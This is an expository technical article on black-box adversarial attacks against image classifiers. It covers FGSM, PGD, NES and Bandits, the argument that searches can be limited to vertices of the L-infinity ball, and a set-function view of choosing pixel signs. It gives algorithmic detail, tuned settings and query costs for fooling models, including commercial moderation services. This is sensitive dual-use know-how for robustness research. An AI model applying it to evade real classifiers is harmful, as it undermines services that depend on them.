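# Black-box attacks that search the vertices of the L-infinity ball by flipping signs

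## Attacking a classifier through its scores alone

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an attacker changes the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it "gibbon". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that imperceptible, non-random changes could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Theoretical work on the effect continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

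In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. He submits images, reads the scores that come back and decides what to submit next. Many such attacks first estimate a gradient, which is the list of rates at which the model's error changes with each pixel value. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, proposed to stop doing this and reduced the task to choosing a sign for each pixel value, plus to raise it or minus to lower it. Both proposals respond to the gradient-estimating attacks of 2017 and 2018, which imitate methods that use the true gradient.

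### The rules of the attack

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, giving n = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 pixel values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, takes images of this size. It is the main target in the experiments on NES and Bandits, the two attacks described below.

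Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The attacker must respect the limit

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon .$$

The L-infinity ball around x contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. It is shaped like a box because each value can move anywhere within its own interval, regardless of how far the others move. A corner of the box, or vertex, is an image in which every value has moved by exactly ε, up or down. Experiments on ImageNet often set ε to 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The box is a crude stand-in for the set of images that look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research.

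An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give one label chosen in advance. Both maximise a function f inside the box, usually based on the cross-entropy loss L(x′, y), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to label y. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as it falls. An untargeted attack uses f(x′) = L(x′, y), where y is the true label, because increasing this loss makes the correct label less probable. A targeted attack uses f(x′) = −L(x′, t), where t is the label the attacker wants.

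The threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker's aims and means, determines what the attacker can learn about f. In the white-box setting, he has the network's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss exactly. In the black-box setting considered here, he has only a loss oracle, which returns the scores or the loss for each image he submits, but no gradient. Each submission is one query. The query budget is the number of queries after which the attack on an image counts as a failure. The success rate is the share of images, among those the network initially classifies correctly, on which the attack reaches its goal within the budget.

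It makes sense to measure an attack by the number of queries it needs, because commercial services charge for queries and limit their rate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai, a content-moderation service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack needing a million queries would cost about $2,400 for a single image.

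Many real services reveal less than a loss oracle does. Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only some of the top labels when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it, and a photo-tagging application may show labels with no scores at all. Moon and colleagues say that attacks that see only the model's decision need up to a million queries per image, and they leave that setting aside. To avoid most of the querying, an attacker can instead train a substitute network to mimic the target and attack the substitute with white-box methods, hoping that the resulting images also fool the target. They don't always, and targeted examples transfer especially badly.

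### What an attacker does with the true gradient

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts by treating the loss as if it were linear near the original image:

$$L(x',y) \approx L(x,y) + (x'-x)^{\top}\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

Only the last term depends on the attacker's choice, and it is a sum with one entry for each pixel value: the change in that value times the corresponding gradient entry. Because the box gives every value its own interval, he can maximise each entry separately. Where the gradient entry is positive he adds ε, and where it is negative he subtracts ε. The result is

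$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

which is a vertex of the box. For a targeted attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out beside the untargeted version, the attacker subtracts instead, and uses the gradient of the loss for the target label t.

The formula uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the loss rises at rate 0.3 with one pixel value and falls at rate 2 with another, the formula raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε, although the second affects the loss far more. Under the linear approximation, these changes still maximize the loss within the L-infinity ball, because changing the first value less would not allow the second to change more.

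Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the right direction raises the score by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays fixed. With 268,203 inputs, weights of average size 0.001 and ε at 0.05, the score rises by about 13. FGSM finds the most damaging image in the box exactly for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but only approximately for a deep network, because the gradient at the original image may differ from the gradient elsewhere in the box.

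Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the box, which clips any pixel value that is more than ε from its original. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD on ImageNet for reference in the untargeted setting, they took 20 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.05, so a pixel value whose gradient kept the same sign would reach the edge of its interval after five steps and stay there.

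This might not have worked well, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks inside the box. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the choice of peak matters. They took five images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses. On those two datasets, at least, a great many images are about equally good for an attacker, who does not need to find a particular one. The experiments used only gradient-following methods, so they cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that all such methods miss.

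### Recovering a gradient from loss values

A loss oracle does not return gradients, but the attacker can measure slopes by comparing losses. The directional derivative of f along a direction v is the rate at which f changes when the image moves that way, and two loss values estimate it:

$$v^{\top}\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x)}{\delta}.$$

A smaller probe size δ gives a more accurate slope in principle, but it also shrinks the difference between the two losses until rounding and noise obscure it. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) therefore treat δ as a setting to tune.

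If v changes only one pixel value, the formula gives one entry of the gradient. Repeating this for all n values to get the whole gradient takes n + 1 queries, or 268,204 for Inception v3. The more accurate symmetric version compares f(x + δv) with f(x − δv) and takes 2n queries, or 536,406. Choosing other directions does not help by itself. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that n linearly independent directions give a system of n linear equations from which to recover the gradient, and the number of queries still grows in proportion to n. At Clarifai's prices, the cheaper version costs at least about $640 for the gradient at one point, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

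Chen, Zhang and colleagues built the first attack of this kind in *ZOO* (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimisation from function values alone. To save queries, their method never estimates the full gradient. It picks a pixel value at random, estimates the slope for that value with a symmetric difference, updates the value, and repeats this with another. They observed that the estimates need not be very accurate for the attack to succeed, and later attacks relied heavily on this.

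### NES: averaging over random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues took up natural evolution strategies, or NES, a general method for optimising functions without derivatives. Instead of the objective at the current image, NES considers its average over a cloud of noisy copies of that image, f(x + σu), where u is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and σ sets the width of the cloud. The gradient of this average has a convenient form:

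$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f. Moving x shifts the distribution of noisy images, and the formula differentiates the density of that distribution, which the attacker knows because he chose it. He can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling noisy images, querying the classifier on each, and averaging the noise vectors, each weighted by the value returned.

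In practice NES draws the noise in mirrored pairs. With m random directions the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i ,$$

at a cost of 2m queries. For small σ the bracket is close to 2σ times the slope along the direction u_i. Directions along which the objective climbs steeply thus enter the sum with a large weight, and directions along which it falls enter reversed. Pairing also cancels the part of f that is the same on both sides, which would otherwise add a great deal of noise.

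The attacker then uses the estimate in the PGD step. He takes its sign, moves the image by the step size, clips to the box, and draws new directions at the new image. If each estimate uses N queries, a limit of Q queries allows Q/N steps. For their targeted attacks on Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues used a cloud width of 0.001, 50 noisy images per estimate, and a step size of 0.01. The update also uses momentum, which carries part of each estimate into the next.

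A population of 50 is 25 mirrored pairs, so each estimate samples only 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. For a gradient with no special structure, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(m/n) for m directions in n dimensions. Here that is about 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Each step therefore goes only slightly uphill, and the attack works because many such steps add up.

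### Bandits: keeping the estimate and sharing it between neighbours

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry asked whether any method could outperform NES with the same number of queries. They compared NES with least squares, which picks the shortest gradient vector consistent with the measured slopes. They argued that the two are nearly equivalent and that least squares is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand.

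The formal bound behind "nearly equivalent" is weak at realistic sizes. For 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, it allows a gap of 5/4 of the gradient's squared length, but the gap can never exceed the squared length itself. The attack they went on to build does not depend on this bound. It assumes that the attacker knows something about the gradient beforehand, and they had measurements to support that assumption.

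Along the path of an NES attack, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. NES without momentum starts each estimate from scratch, so it discards information that is still mostly valid. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so averaging the gradient over square tiles leaves a vector that points in much the same direction. With tiles six pixels on a side, the attacker has to estimate about 7,500 numbers instead of 268,203.

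Their attack, Bandits, uses both. It takes its name from bandit optimisation, a setting in which a player chooses an action in each round and learns only how well that action did. The attacker keeps a running estimate v of the gradient direction, stored at the coarse resolution of the tiles, and corrects it a little in every round:

1. He draws a random direction u and forms two variants of the current estimate, q₁ = v + δu and q₂ = v − δu. The exploration setting δ controls how far they differ.
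2. He enlarges both to full image size and queries two images, x + cq₁ and x + cq₂, where c is the finite-difference probe.
3. From the two losses he computes a correction,

$$\Delta = \frac{L(x+cq_1,y)-L(x+cq_2,y)}{\delta c}\,u ,$$

which points along u if the first variant raised the loss more and against u if the second did.

4. He updates v with Δ at a learning rate η, and v carries over to the next round.

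(Ilyas and colleagues print the difference in step 3 the other way round, as the gradient of a quantity to minimise, and then add it. The order given here is the one that raises the loss.)

Between these corrections, the attacker moves the image by a step h along the signs of v and clips it to the box. Each correction takes two queries, so Bandits moves the image far more often than NES does with the same number of queries. It relies on an estimate that accumulates over the whole attack.

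For the L-infinity ball, the update in step 4 keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. It converts each entry into a weight p = (v + 1)/2, multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(2ηΔ), and converts the result back. Repeated evidence in one direction pushes an entry towards +1 or −1 but never past it. The vector v that the attacker keeps from round to round is therefore close to a list of provisional signs.

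### What estimating a direction costs

Both attacks use their queries to estimate which direction to move the image. NES measures slopes using noisy copies of the current image, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each pixel value. After querying 50 copies, it takes one step of 0.01. The step uses only the signs of the estimated gradient, so it discards any information about the relative sizes of the entries, as FGSM does. Bandits uses fewer queries per step but has the same structure, with a pair of probes around the current image for every correction to v.

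Both also have settings that the attacker has to choose. NES has the cloud width, the population size, the step size and the momentum. Bandits has the learning rate η, the image step h, the exploration δ, the probe c and the tile size. A black-box attacker has to make more queries to the target for every set of values he tries, whereas a white-box attacker can tune the settings by watching the true gradient.

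The best values also move around a good deal. Moon and colleagues needed working versions of both attacks for their comparisons and published the settings they used. Four of the five for Bandits were:

| Setting | ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, untargeted, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
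| Image step h | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Exploration δ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probe c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The learning rate differs by a factor of a thousand between the first column and the last. Some of that may be due to the CIFAR-10 model, whose developers had trained it on adversarial examples to make it resist attacks. The inventors of Bandits supplied up-to-date values for the first column on request. For CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues ran a grid search, and the values they list for each attack make 135 combinations. They could do this because they ran the target model themselves.

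Moon and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, and there is evidence on the other side. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tuned Bandits on Inception v3, and the same settings still succeeded on most images against two other ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. So an attacker who knows what kind of images the target handles can probably tune on a public model for the same kind of images and reuse the settings. Moon and colleagues retuned when they changed the dataset, the size of the box or the goal of the attack. An attacker without a suitable public model would have to do that tuning on the target, and the reported number of queries per image doesn't include the queries this would take.

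## Why the search can be limited to vertices

To avoid estimating a gradient, Moon and colleagues have the attacker try only the vertices of the box. This rules out every image in which some pixel value has changed by less than ε. The attacker loses nothing if at least one vertex works as well as the best image anywhere in the box. Whether such a vertex exists depends on the shape of the loss and on whether the attack is untargeted or targeted.

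### The linear-program argument

The argument starts from the approximation behind FGSM, in which the objective f changes linearly with the image. Write δ = x′ − x for the change to the image and g for the gradient of f at the original. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\epsilon \le \delta_i \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every } i .$$

This is a linear program, since its objective and constraints are all linear. By a standard theorem, a linear program over a bounded region like this one has an optimal solution at an extreme point, one that does not lie between two other points of the region. The extreme points of a box are its vertices, so some vertex is optimal.

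For a box, the theorem only confirms the reasoning behind FGSM that the best change to each pixel value is δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). Where gᵢ is zero, every point in the interval is equally good, including both ends. So at least one of the best images is a vertex, though others may not be.

If the approximation holds, a black-box attacker knows that the answer is a vertex even without knowing g, and can look for it by comparing the losses of different vertices. The argument covers both untargeted and targeted attacks because it treats f as linear in either case.

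Moon and colleagues interpret PGD in the same way, as solving a linear program at every step with a new gradient. More exactly, each step solves the program over a small box of half-width α around the current image, and the projection then clips the result to the large box. If the sign of a gradient entry keeps reversing, that pixel value moves back and forth and may never reach an end of its interval. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that PGD stops at a vertex.

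### Pixels that are nearly black or white

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, accordingly define the set of allowed changes by two conditions: no value changes by more than ε, and the altered image stays in the valid range. The interval for pixel value i is then

$$\big[\max(0,\,x_i-\epsilon),\; \min(1,\,x_i+\epsilon)\big].$$

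With ε at 0.05, a value of 0.02 can go down only to 0 but up to 0.07. A value that starts at 0 can't go down at all, so the lower end of its interval is the original value. The limits still apply to each value separately, so the allowed images form a smaller box, and the linear-program argument works as before with the ends of each interval in place of plus and minus ε. Every interval keeps some length, so the number of vertices stays the same. An attacker can work with a list of signs, add or subtract ε according to each sign, and clip the image before submitting it.

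Clipping affects measurements. A pixel value at the end of a shortened interval has moved by less than ε, so a count of values that moved by exactly ε excludes it.

### Convexity is enough

The conclusion also holds under a weaker assumption than linearity, that f is convex in each pixel value separately. This means that with all the other values fixed, the graph of f against that one value is straight or bends upward. Such a graph reaches its maximum over an interval at one of the two ends. The attacker can therefore start from any image in the box and move each of the n values in turn to whichever end gives the higher f. No move lowers f, and the result is a vertex, so the best vertex is at least as good as the best image in the box.

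A function can meet this condition without being convex as a whole. For example, the product x₁x₂ is linear in each input when the other is fixed, but it bends downward along the diagonal x₂ = −x₁. Over the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1, it reaches its maximum at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best sign for x₁ depends on the sign of x₂, so the attacker can't choose each sign separately, as they could under the linear approximation, where each pixel value has a best sign regardless of the others.

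To apply this to a classifier, write z_k for the logit of label k, the raw score that the network computes before it converts its scores into probabilities. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for label y is

$$L(x',y)=\log\sum_k \exp\big(z_k(x')-z_y(x')\big).$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. It remains convex in x′ if each logit is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. So if the logits are affine across the whole box, the untargeted objective reaches its maximum at a vertex, even though the loss is curved.

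### A guarantee for untargeted attacks only

An untargeted attacker wants a wrong label and raises the loss only to get one. If the logits are affine and the box contains any untargeted adversarial example, then at least one vertex is also an adversarial example. Suppose some image in the box is adversarial because label k has a higher logit there than the true label y. The difference z_k − z_y is affine, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a vertex, and that maximum is positive because the difference is already positive at the adversarial image. The model therefore misclassifies the vertex, either as k or as a third label with a still higher logit.

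This vertex need not be the one with the highest cross-entropy when there are more than two labels. Suppose the model gives the true label 48% and a rival 52% at one vertex, while at another it gives the true label 37% and two rivals 33% and 30%. The loss is higher at the second vertex (about 1.0 against 0.7), but the model is wrong only at the first. This can happen with affine logits, so an attacker who only maximises the loss could miss a successful attack. Maximising the largest rival logit minus the true one avoids this. That quantity is also convex when the logits are affine, and it becomes positive when the label changes. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses it, with the sign reversed as a loss to minimise, in a black-box attack that sets pixels to plus or minus ε one at a time.

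Targeted attacks have no such guarantee. The logit of the target t must exceed every other logit, and the images where it does may all lie in the interior of the box. When the logits are affine, the objective −L(x′, t) is also concave rather than convex, and a concave function can reach its maximum anywhere in the box.

A classifier with one input x and three labels is enough to show this. Let the original be x = 0 and the box be the interval from −1 to 1, with these logits:

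| Label | Logit | At x = −1 | At x = 0 | At x = 0.5 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 4x − 3 | −7 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 − 4x | 5 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The target is more probable than the second label when x is below 0.75 and more probable than the third when x is above 0.25, so it is the top label only between those two values. Its probability is 58% at x = 0.5, but only 27% at the vertex x = 1 and less than 1% at the vertex x = −1, and it is not the top label at either vertex. At the original, the objective increases with x, so FGSM would jump to x = 1 and skip the whole interval where the target is the top label. PGD with small enough steps would stop inside that interval.

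The example depends on having a single input. Suppose x is instead the average of four pixel values, each between −1 and 1. If three are 1 and the fourth is −1, the average is 0.5, in the middle of the winning interval, and the image is a vertex. With many pixels, mixtures of signs can reach most of the intermediate values that a single sign cannot.

Suppose that the logits are affine, that there are K labels, and that some image in the box succeeds as a targeted attack. Linear programming then shows that some successful image has all but at most K − 1 of its pixel values at an end of their interval. To see why, let m be the smallest margin by which the target beats another label at the original successful image. The images in the box at which the target beats every other label by at least m form a region with flat sides, which has at least one corner. If images have n pixel values, at least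 n constraints hold with equality at a corner. At most K − 1 of these are conditions on labels, so at least n − K + 1 are limits on pixel values. For Inception v3 and the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, at most 999 of the 268,203 values, or less than 0.4%, would be in between. The bound guarantees nothing for the classifier with one input and three labels, because it allows up to two values in between and that classifier has only one.

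### Where PGD stops on a real network

Deep networks are not affine across the whole box. Many are piecewise affine because their units output either zero or their input, but a box of the size used in attacks usually crosses many pieces. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) states that the adversarial examples for a simple model lie at a corner of the square, while the best one for a deep network can lie inside the allowed region, where the gradient is zero.

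For a smooth objective, one can bound how much the restriction to vertices costs. Suppose f never bends downward along any single pixel value with a second derivative below −c. Let δ* be the best change in the box. Then

$$\max_{\text{vertices}} f \;\ge\; f(x+\delta^*) - \frac{c}{2}\sum_i\big(\epsilon^2-\delta_i^{*2}\big).$$

This follows from rounding one value of δ* to +ε or −ε at random, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. The slope term then averages to zero, and the curvature lowers the attacker's objective by at most c/2 times the variance, which is ε² − δ*ᵢ². At least one of the two ends does as well as this average, so the attacker keeps that end and moves to the next value. Values already at an end lose nothing, and rounding a value exactly in the middle lowers the objective by at most cε²/2. This is a reason to check how close strong adversarial examples are to vertices,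 though calculating the bound requires knowing c.

Moon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by running white-box PGD until it converged against a Wide ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on adversarial examples. They allowed each value to change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and plotted a histogram of the resulting changes. They report that the solutions lie mostly on vertices, and that PGD on ImageNet gave similar results. However, the histogram shows changes to single pixel values, and an image is a vertex only if all of its values are at an end of their allowed range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even if 99% of them were at the ends, about 30 would not be.

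One objection to this evidence is that PGD itself pushes values to the ends of their allowed range. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every step moves each value by the full step size, however small the entry is, and clipping stops the value at the limit. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes this use of signs as a trade-off. Taking signs makes full use of the allowed change but restricts each step to a fixed set of directions, only eight for an image with two values.

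To get a sense of how large the effect could be, suppose each gradient sign were an independent coin flip. With a step of 2, which Moon and colleagues use for PGD elsewhere on this network, a value that starts at the original would move among nine positions from −8 to 8. In the long run it would spend equal time at each, so about 22% of the values would be at an end. A histogram with most of its mass at the ends is well above 22%, which implies that many gradient entries keep their sign from step to step. With larger steps, random signs alone would put more values at the ends. A step of 2ε sends every value to an end immediately, wherever it was before.

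### Taking the sign function away

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, ran a comparison that bears directly on the objection. They attacked a network trained to resist such attacks on the CIFAR-10 test images, with ε at 8/255 and seven steps, using three update rules:

- Ordinary PGD uses only the gradient's signs.
- Raw PGD adds the step size times the gradient itself and clips the result.
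- Raw gradient descent, or RGD, also adds the gradient itself, but to a hidden copy of the change that never gets clipped. It clips only the version that it shows to the network.

The hidden copy matters because clipping discards how far a value was pushed past the limit. Suppose a value receives a strong push upward, far past the limit, and then a weak push downward. Raw PGD clips off the excess after the first push, so the second push moves the value back inside the box, whereas RGD keeps the excess in the hidden copy, so the value stays at the limit.

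| Update rule | Values at the limit after step 1 | Values at the limit after step 7 | Images still classified correctly after step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 31.7% | 86.9% | 43.19% |
| Raw PGD | 24.2% | 59.1% | 44.54% |
| RGD | 34.5% | 70.6% | 42.88% |

The objection is partly right, because sign steps account for a good part of the concentration that Moon and colleagues saw. Without the sign function, the share of values at the limit drops from 87% to 59% or 71%. But most values still reach the limit when the attacker uses the gradient's actual sizes, and the share was still rising when the runs ended, by 1.7 percentage points in the last step of raw PGD and 1.6 in the last step of RGD.

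Clipping is less of a problem for Moon and colleagues' argument than the sign steps are. If clipping keeps a value from going past the limit, the objective is still rising there, so the limit is the right place for that value. At a true maximum over the box, any value strictly inside its interval must have a gradient entry of zero.

The strongest of the three attacks has a smaller share of its values at the limit than ordinary PGD, so a larger share does not by itself make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues attribute PGD's lead over raw PGD to its larger changes, citing a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. The theorem only gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise for a change of a given size, so it doesn't show that a larger change makes the loss rise more.

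RGD, which uses the sizes of the gradient entries, has only a small advantage over ordinary PGD, which discards them. In 19 further comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks' accuracy under RGD was equal to or lower than under PGD, and the gap exceeded one percentage point only once.

The values that remain inside the interval also do not necessarily give a higher loss there than at the ends. Yang and colleagues note that raw PGD leaves many values at their starting point of zero. Their gradient entries may be so small that seven steps barely move them. In that case their position hardly affects the loss, and having to choose a sign for each would barely weaken the attack. Counting the values at the limit cannot distinguish these from values for which the loss peaks inside the interval. A better test would be to round every inside value to an end and measure the loss again.

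### Counts from other attacks

*GreedyPixel* gives a more recent count. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD, with ε at 4/255. They write that 70.43% of the changes were at plus or minus ε and use this to justify leaving out the values in between, but that figure is for CIFAR-10 alone. The share on ImageNet was 42.23%, and the average of the two is 56.33%. An even spread over the nine whole-number steps from −4 to 4 would have put 22% of the changes at the ends, so the ends are clearly over-represented on both datasets. But most of the values were not at plus or minus ε on ImageNet, where Moon and colleagues reported results like those on CIFAR-10.

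Some of the difference may be an artefact of the count, which leaves out values that reached black or white before they reached ε. The attacks may also not have needed to move values all the way to ε. In the same paper, AutoAttack fooled the undefended ImageNet networks on every image at this ε, and an attack that succeeds so easily may do so with many values well inside their intervals. The count therefore shows where AutoAttack's examples lie, but not whether vertices would also have worked.

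Dai and colleagues provide evidence that successful adversarial images can lie far from any vertex. They say that transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute network, push a substantial fraction of perturbation values close to ±ε and leave visible speckles. To counter this, they add a penalty on the largest change in the image. When they applied it to MI-FGSM, an attack that adds momentum to sign steps, with ε at 16/255, the average success rate over eight networks, including the substitute, rose from 42.86% to 44.19%, and image quality improved.

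They suggest that the penalty works by reducing the number of values at the limit, but they call this only a plausible explanation and give no count. Their image quality scores give a rough upper bound on that number. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, would be about 24.05 decibels if every value had moved by the full 16. It was 26.92 for MI-FGSM and 29.48 with the penalty, which correspond to average squared changes of about 52% and 29% of the maximum. Each value at the limit contributes the maximum, so at most about 52% of the values were at the limit without the penalty, and at most about 29% with it. This estimate treats the average score as if it came from one typical image. With the penalty, the attack fooled the networks slightly more often even though most values stayed well inside their intervals.

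The same experiments show a weakness in another justification for using vertices. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) considers only the vertices, "with little cost of generality", on the grounds that PGD nearly always uses its whole budget. But under the L-infinity norm, changing a single pixel value by ε uses the whole budget. In most of Dai and colleagues' results, the largest change was still exactly ε with the penalty in place. Using the whole budget puts an image somewhere on the surface of the box, and the vertices are a tiny part of that surface.

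Even so, an attacker only needs some vertex to be good enough. The most direct evidence that one is comes from Moon and colleagues, who used 100 CIFAR-10 images and the same network as in the histogram. They found that a local search confined to vertices reached slightly higher losses than PGD, which could use the whole box. This suggests that an attacker who searches only vertices does no worse than one who uses PGD. It does not prove that the best vertex matches the best image in the box, because PGD may itself miss that image.

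### Choosing among 2ⁿ vertices

Limiting the search to vertices leaves a choice between two signs for each of n pixel values, which makes 2ⁿ candidates. This number has 925 digits for a CIFAR-10 image and 80,738 digits for an image at Inception v3's resolution, so trying every candidate is infeasible.

Moon and colleagues write that finding the exact solution is NP-hard "as naïve exhaustive solution requires combinatorial" numbers of queries. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. A large number of candidates is not enough to make a problem NP-hard. If f were exactly linear, there would still be 2ⁿ vertices, but the attacker could find the best one with n + 1 queries by querying one vertex, flipping each sign in turn, and keeping the flips that raise f. Proving NP-hardness requires showing that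 the problem can encode another problem already known to be NP-hard.

Such proofs exist for closely related problems. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) cites work from 2017 by Katz and colleagues for the hardness of finding the smallest change that fools a non-trivial classifier. For the vertex problem itself, a short construction is enough. Take a graph, a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and give each point one pixel value δᵢ between −ε and ε. Let

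$$f(\delta)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{joined}} |\delta_i-\delta_j| .$$

A network with one hidden layer can compute this function, because |a| is the sum of max(0, a) and max(0, −a). At a vertex, each line adds 2ε if its two points have different signs and nothing if they have the same sign. The best vertex therefore splits the points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them. Finding that split is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The search is hard even though the function is convex and therefore reaches its maximum over the ball at a vertex.

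These results assume that the attacker has a full description of the network. A loss oracle gives him less information, and without any assumption about f he might have to try every vertex, since f could be zero at all of them except one. But this hardness concerns finding the exact maximum in the worst case. A trained image classifier is not an arbitrary function, and the attacker can stop at the first vertex that changes the label.

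## Choosing which pixels go up: set functions and submodularity

At a vertex, every pixel value has moved by ε, either up or down, so a list of the values that went up describes the whole image. Moon and colleagues call this list S. It is a subset of V, the set of all n pixel values, and the attacker's objective becomes a function of sets:

$$F(S)=f\Big(x+\epsilon\sum_{i\in S}e_i-\epsilon\sum_{i\notin S}e_i\Big),$$

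where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The attacker looks for the set C with the highest F. There are still 2ⁿ candidates, but the new form lets him borrow from a large body of work on maximising set functions.

The empty set stands for the image with every value lowered by ε, not for the original image, and V stands for the image with every value raised. Adding a pixel value to S therefore moves it by 2ε, from one end of its interval to the other. The marginal gain of a pixel value e at S is the resulting change in the objective:

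$$\Delta(e\mid S)=F(S\cup\{e\})-F(S).$$

An attacker who already knows F(S) can measure a marginal gain with one query.

If f were exactly linear with gradient g, the marginal gain of e would be 2εgₑ for every S, and the attacker could decide each element separately. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) likewise proves that when an attacker who replaces words in a document linearises the classifier, the objective is a sum with one fixed weight per replaced word. Searching over sets makes sense only if the gain from raising one pixel value depends on which others are raised.

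### Gains that shrink

A set function is submodular if the marginal gain of an element never grows as the set grows. For every A ⊆ B and every e outside B,

$$\Delta(e\mid A)\ge\Delta(e\mid B).$$

Sensor placement is a typical example of submodularity, since a new sensor adds less information when others already cover the area. Simple methods for maximizing submodular functions come with guarantees. Greedy insertion starts from the empty set and keeps adding the element with the largest gain. If a submodular function F is also monotone, meaning that adding an element never lowers its value, and the set may contain at most k elements, greedy insertion reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%.

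That guarantee doesn't apply to the vertex problem, because S may have any size and F is not monotone: raising a pixel value often lowers the loss. If F were monotone, the best set would be V. In *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions*, Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009) prove two results for non-negative submodular functions that need not be monotone. A local search reaches at least one third of the maximum, and no method can guarantee more than half without exponentially many queries.

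They also prove that a uniformly random set reaches at least a quarter of the maximum on average. One third is modest by comparison, and the result gives a test of whether F is submodular that takes little compute. In an untargeted attack, F is the cross-entropy loss, which is never negative. If F is submodular and the best vertex has a loss of 10, images with random signs must have an average loss of at least 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 8% for the true label. So if random signs leave the average loss near zero while some vertex has a high loss, F cannot be submodular.

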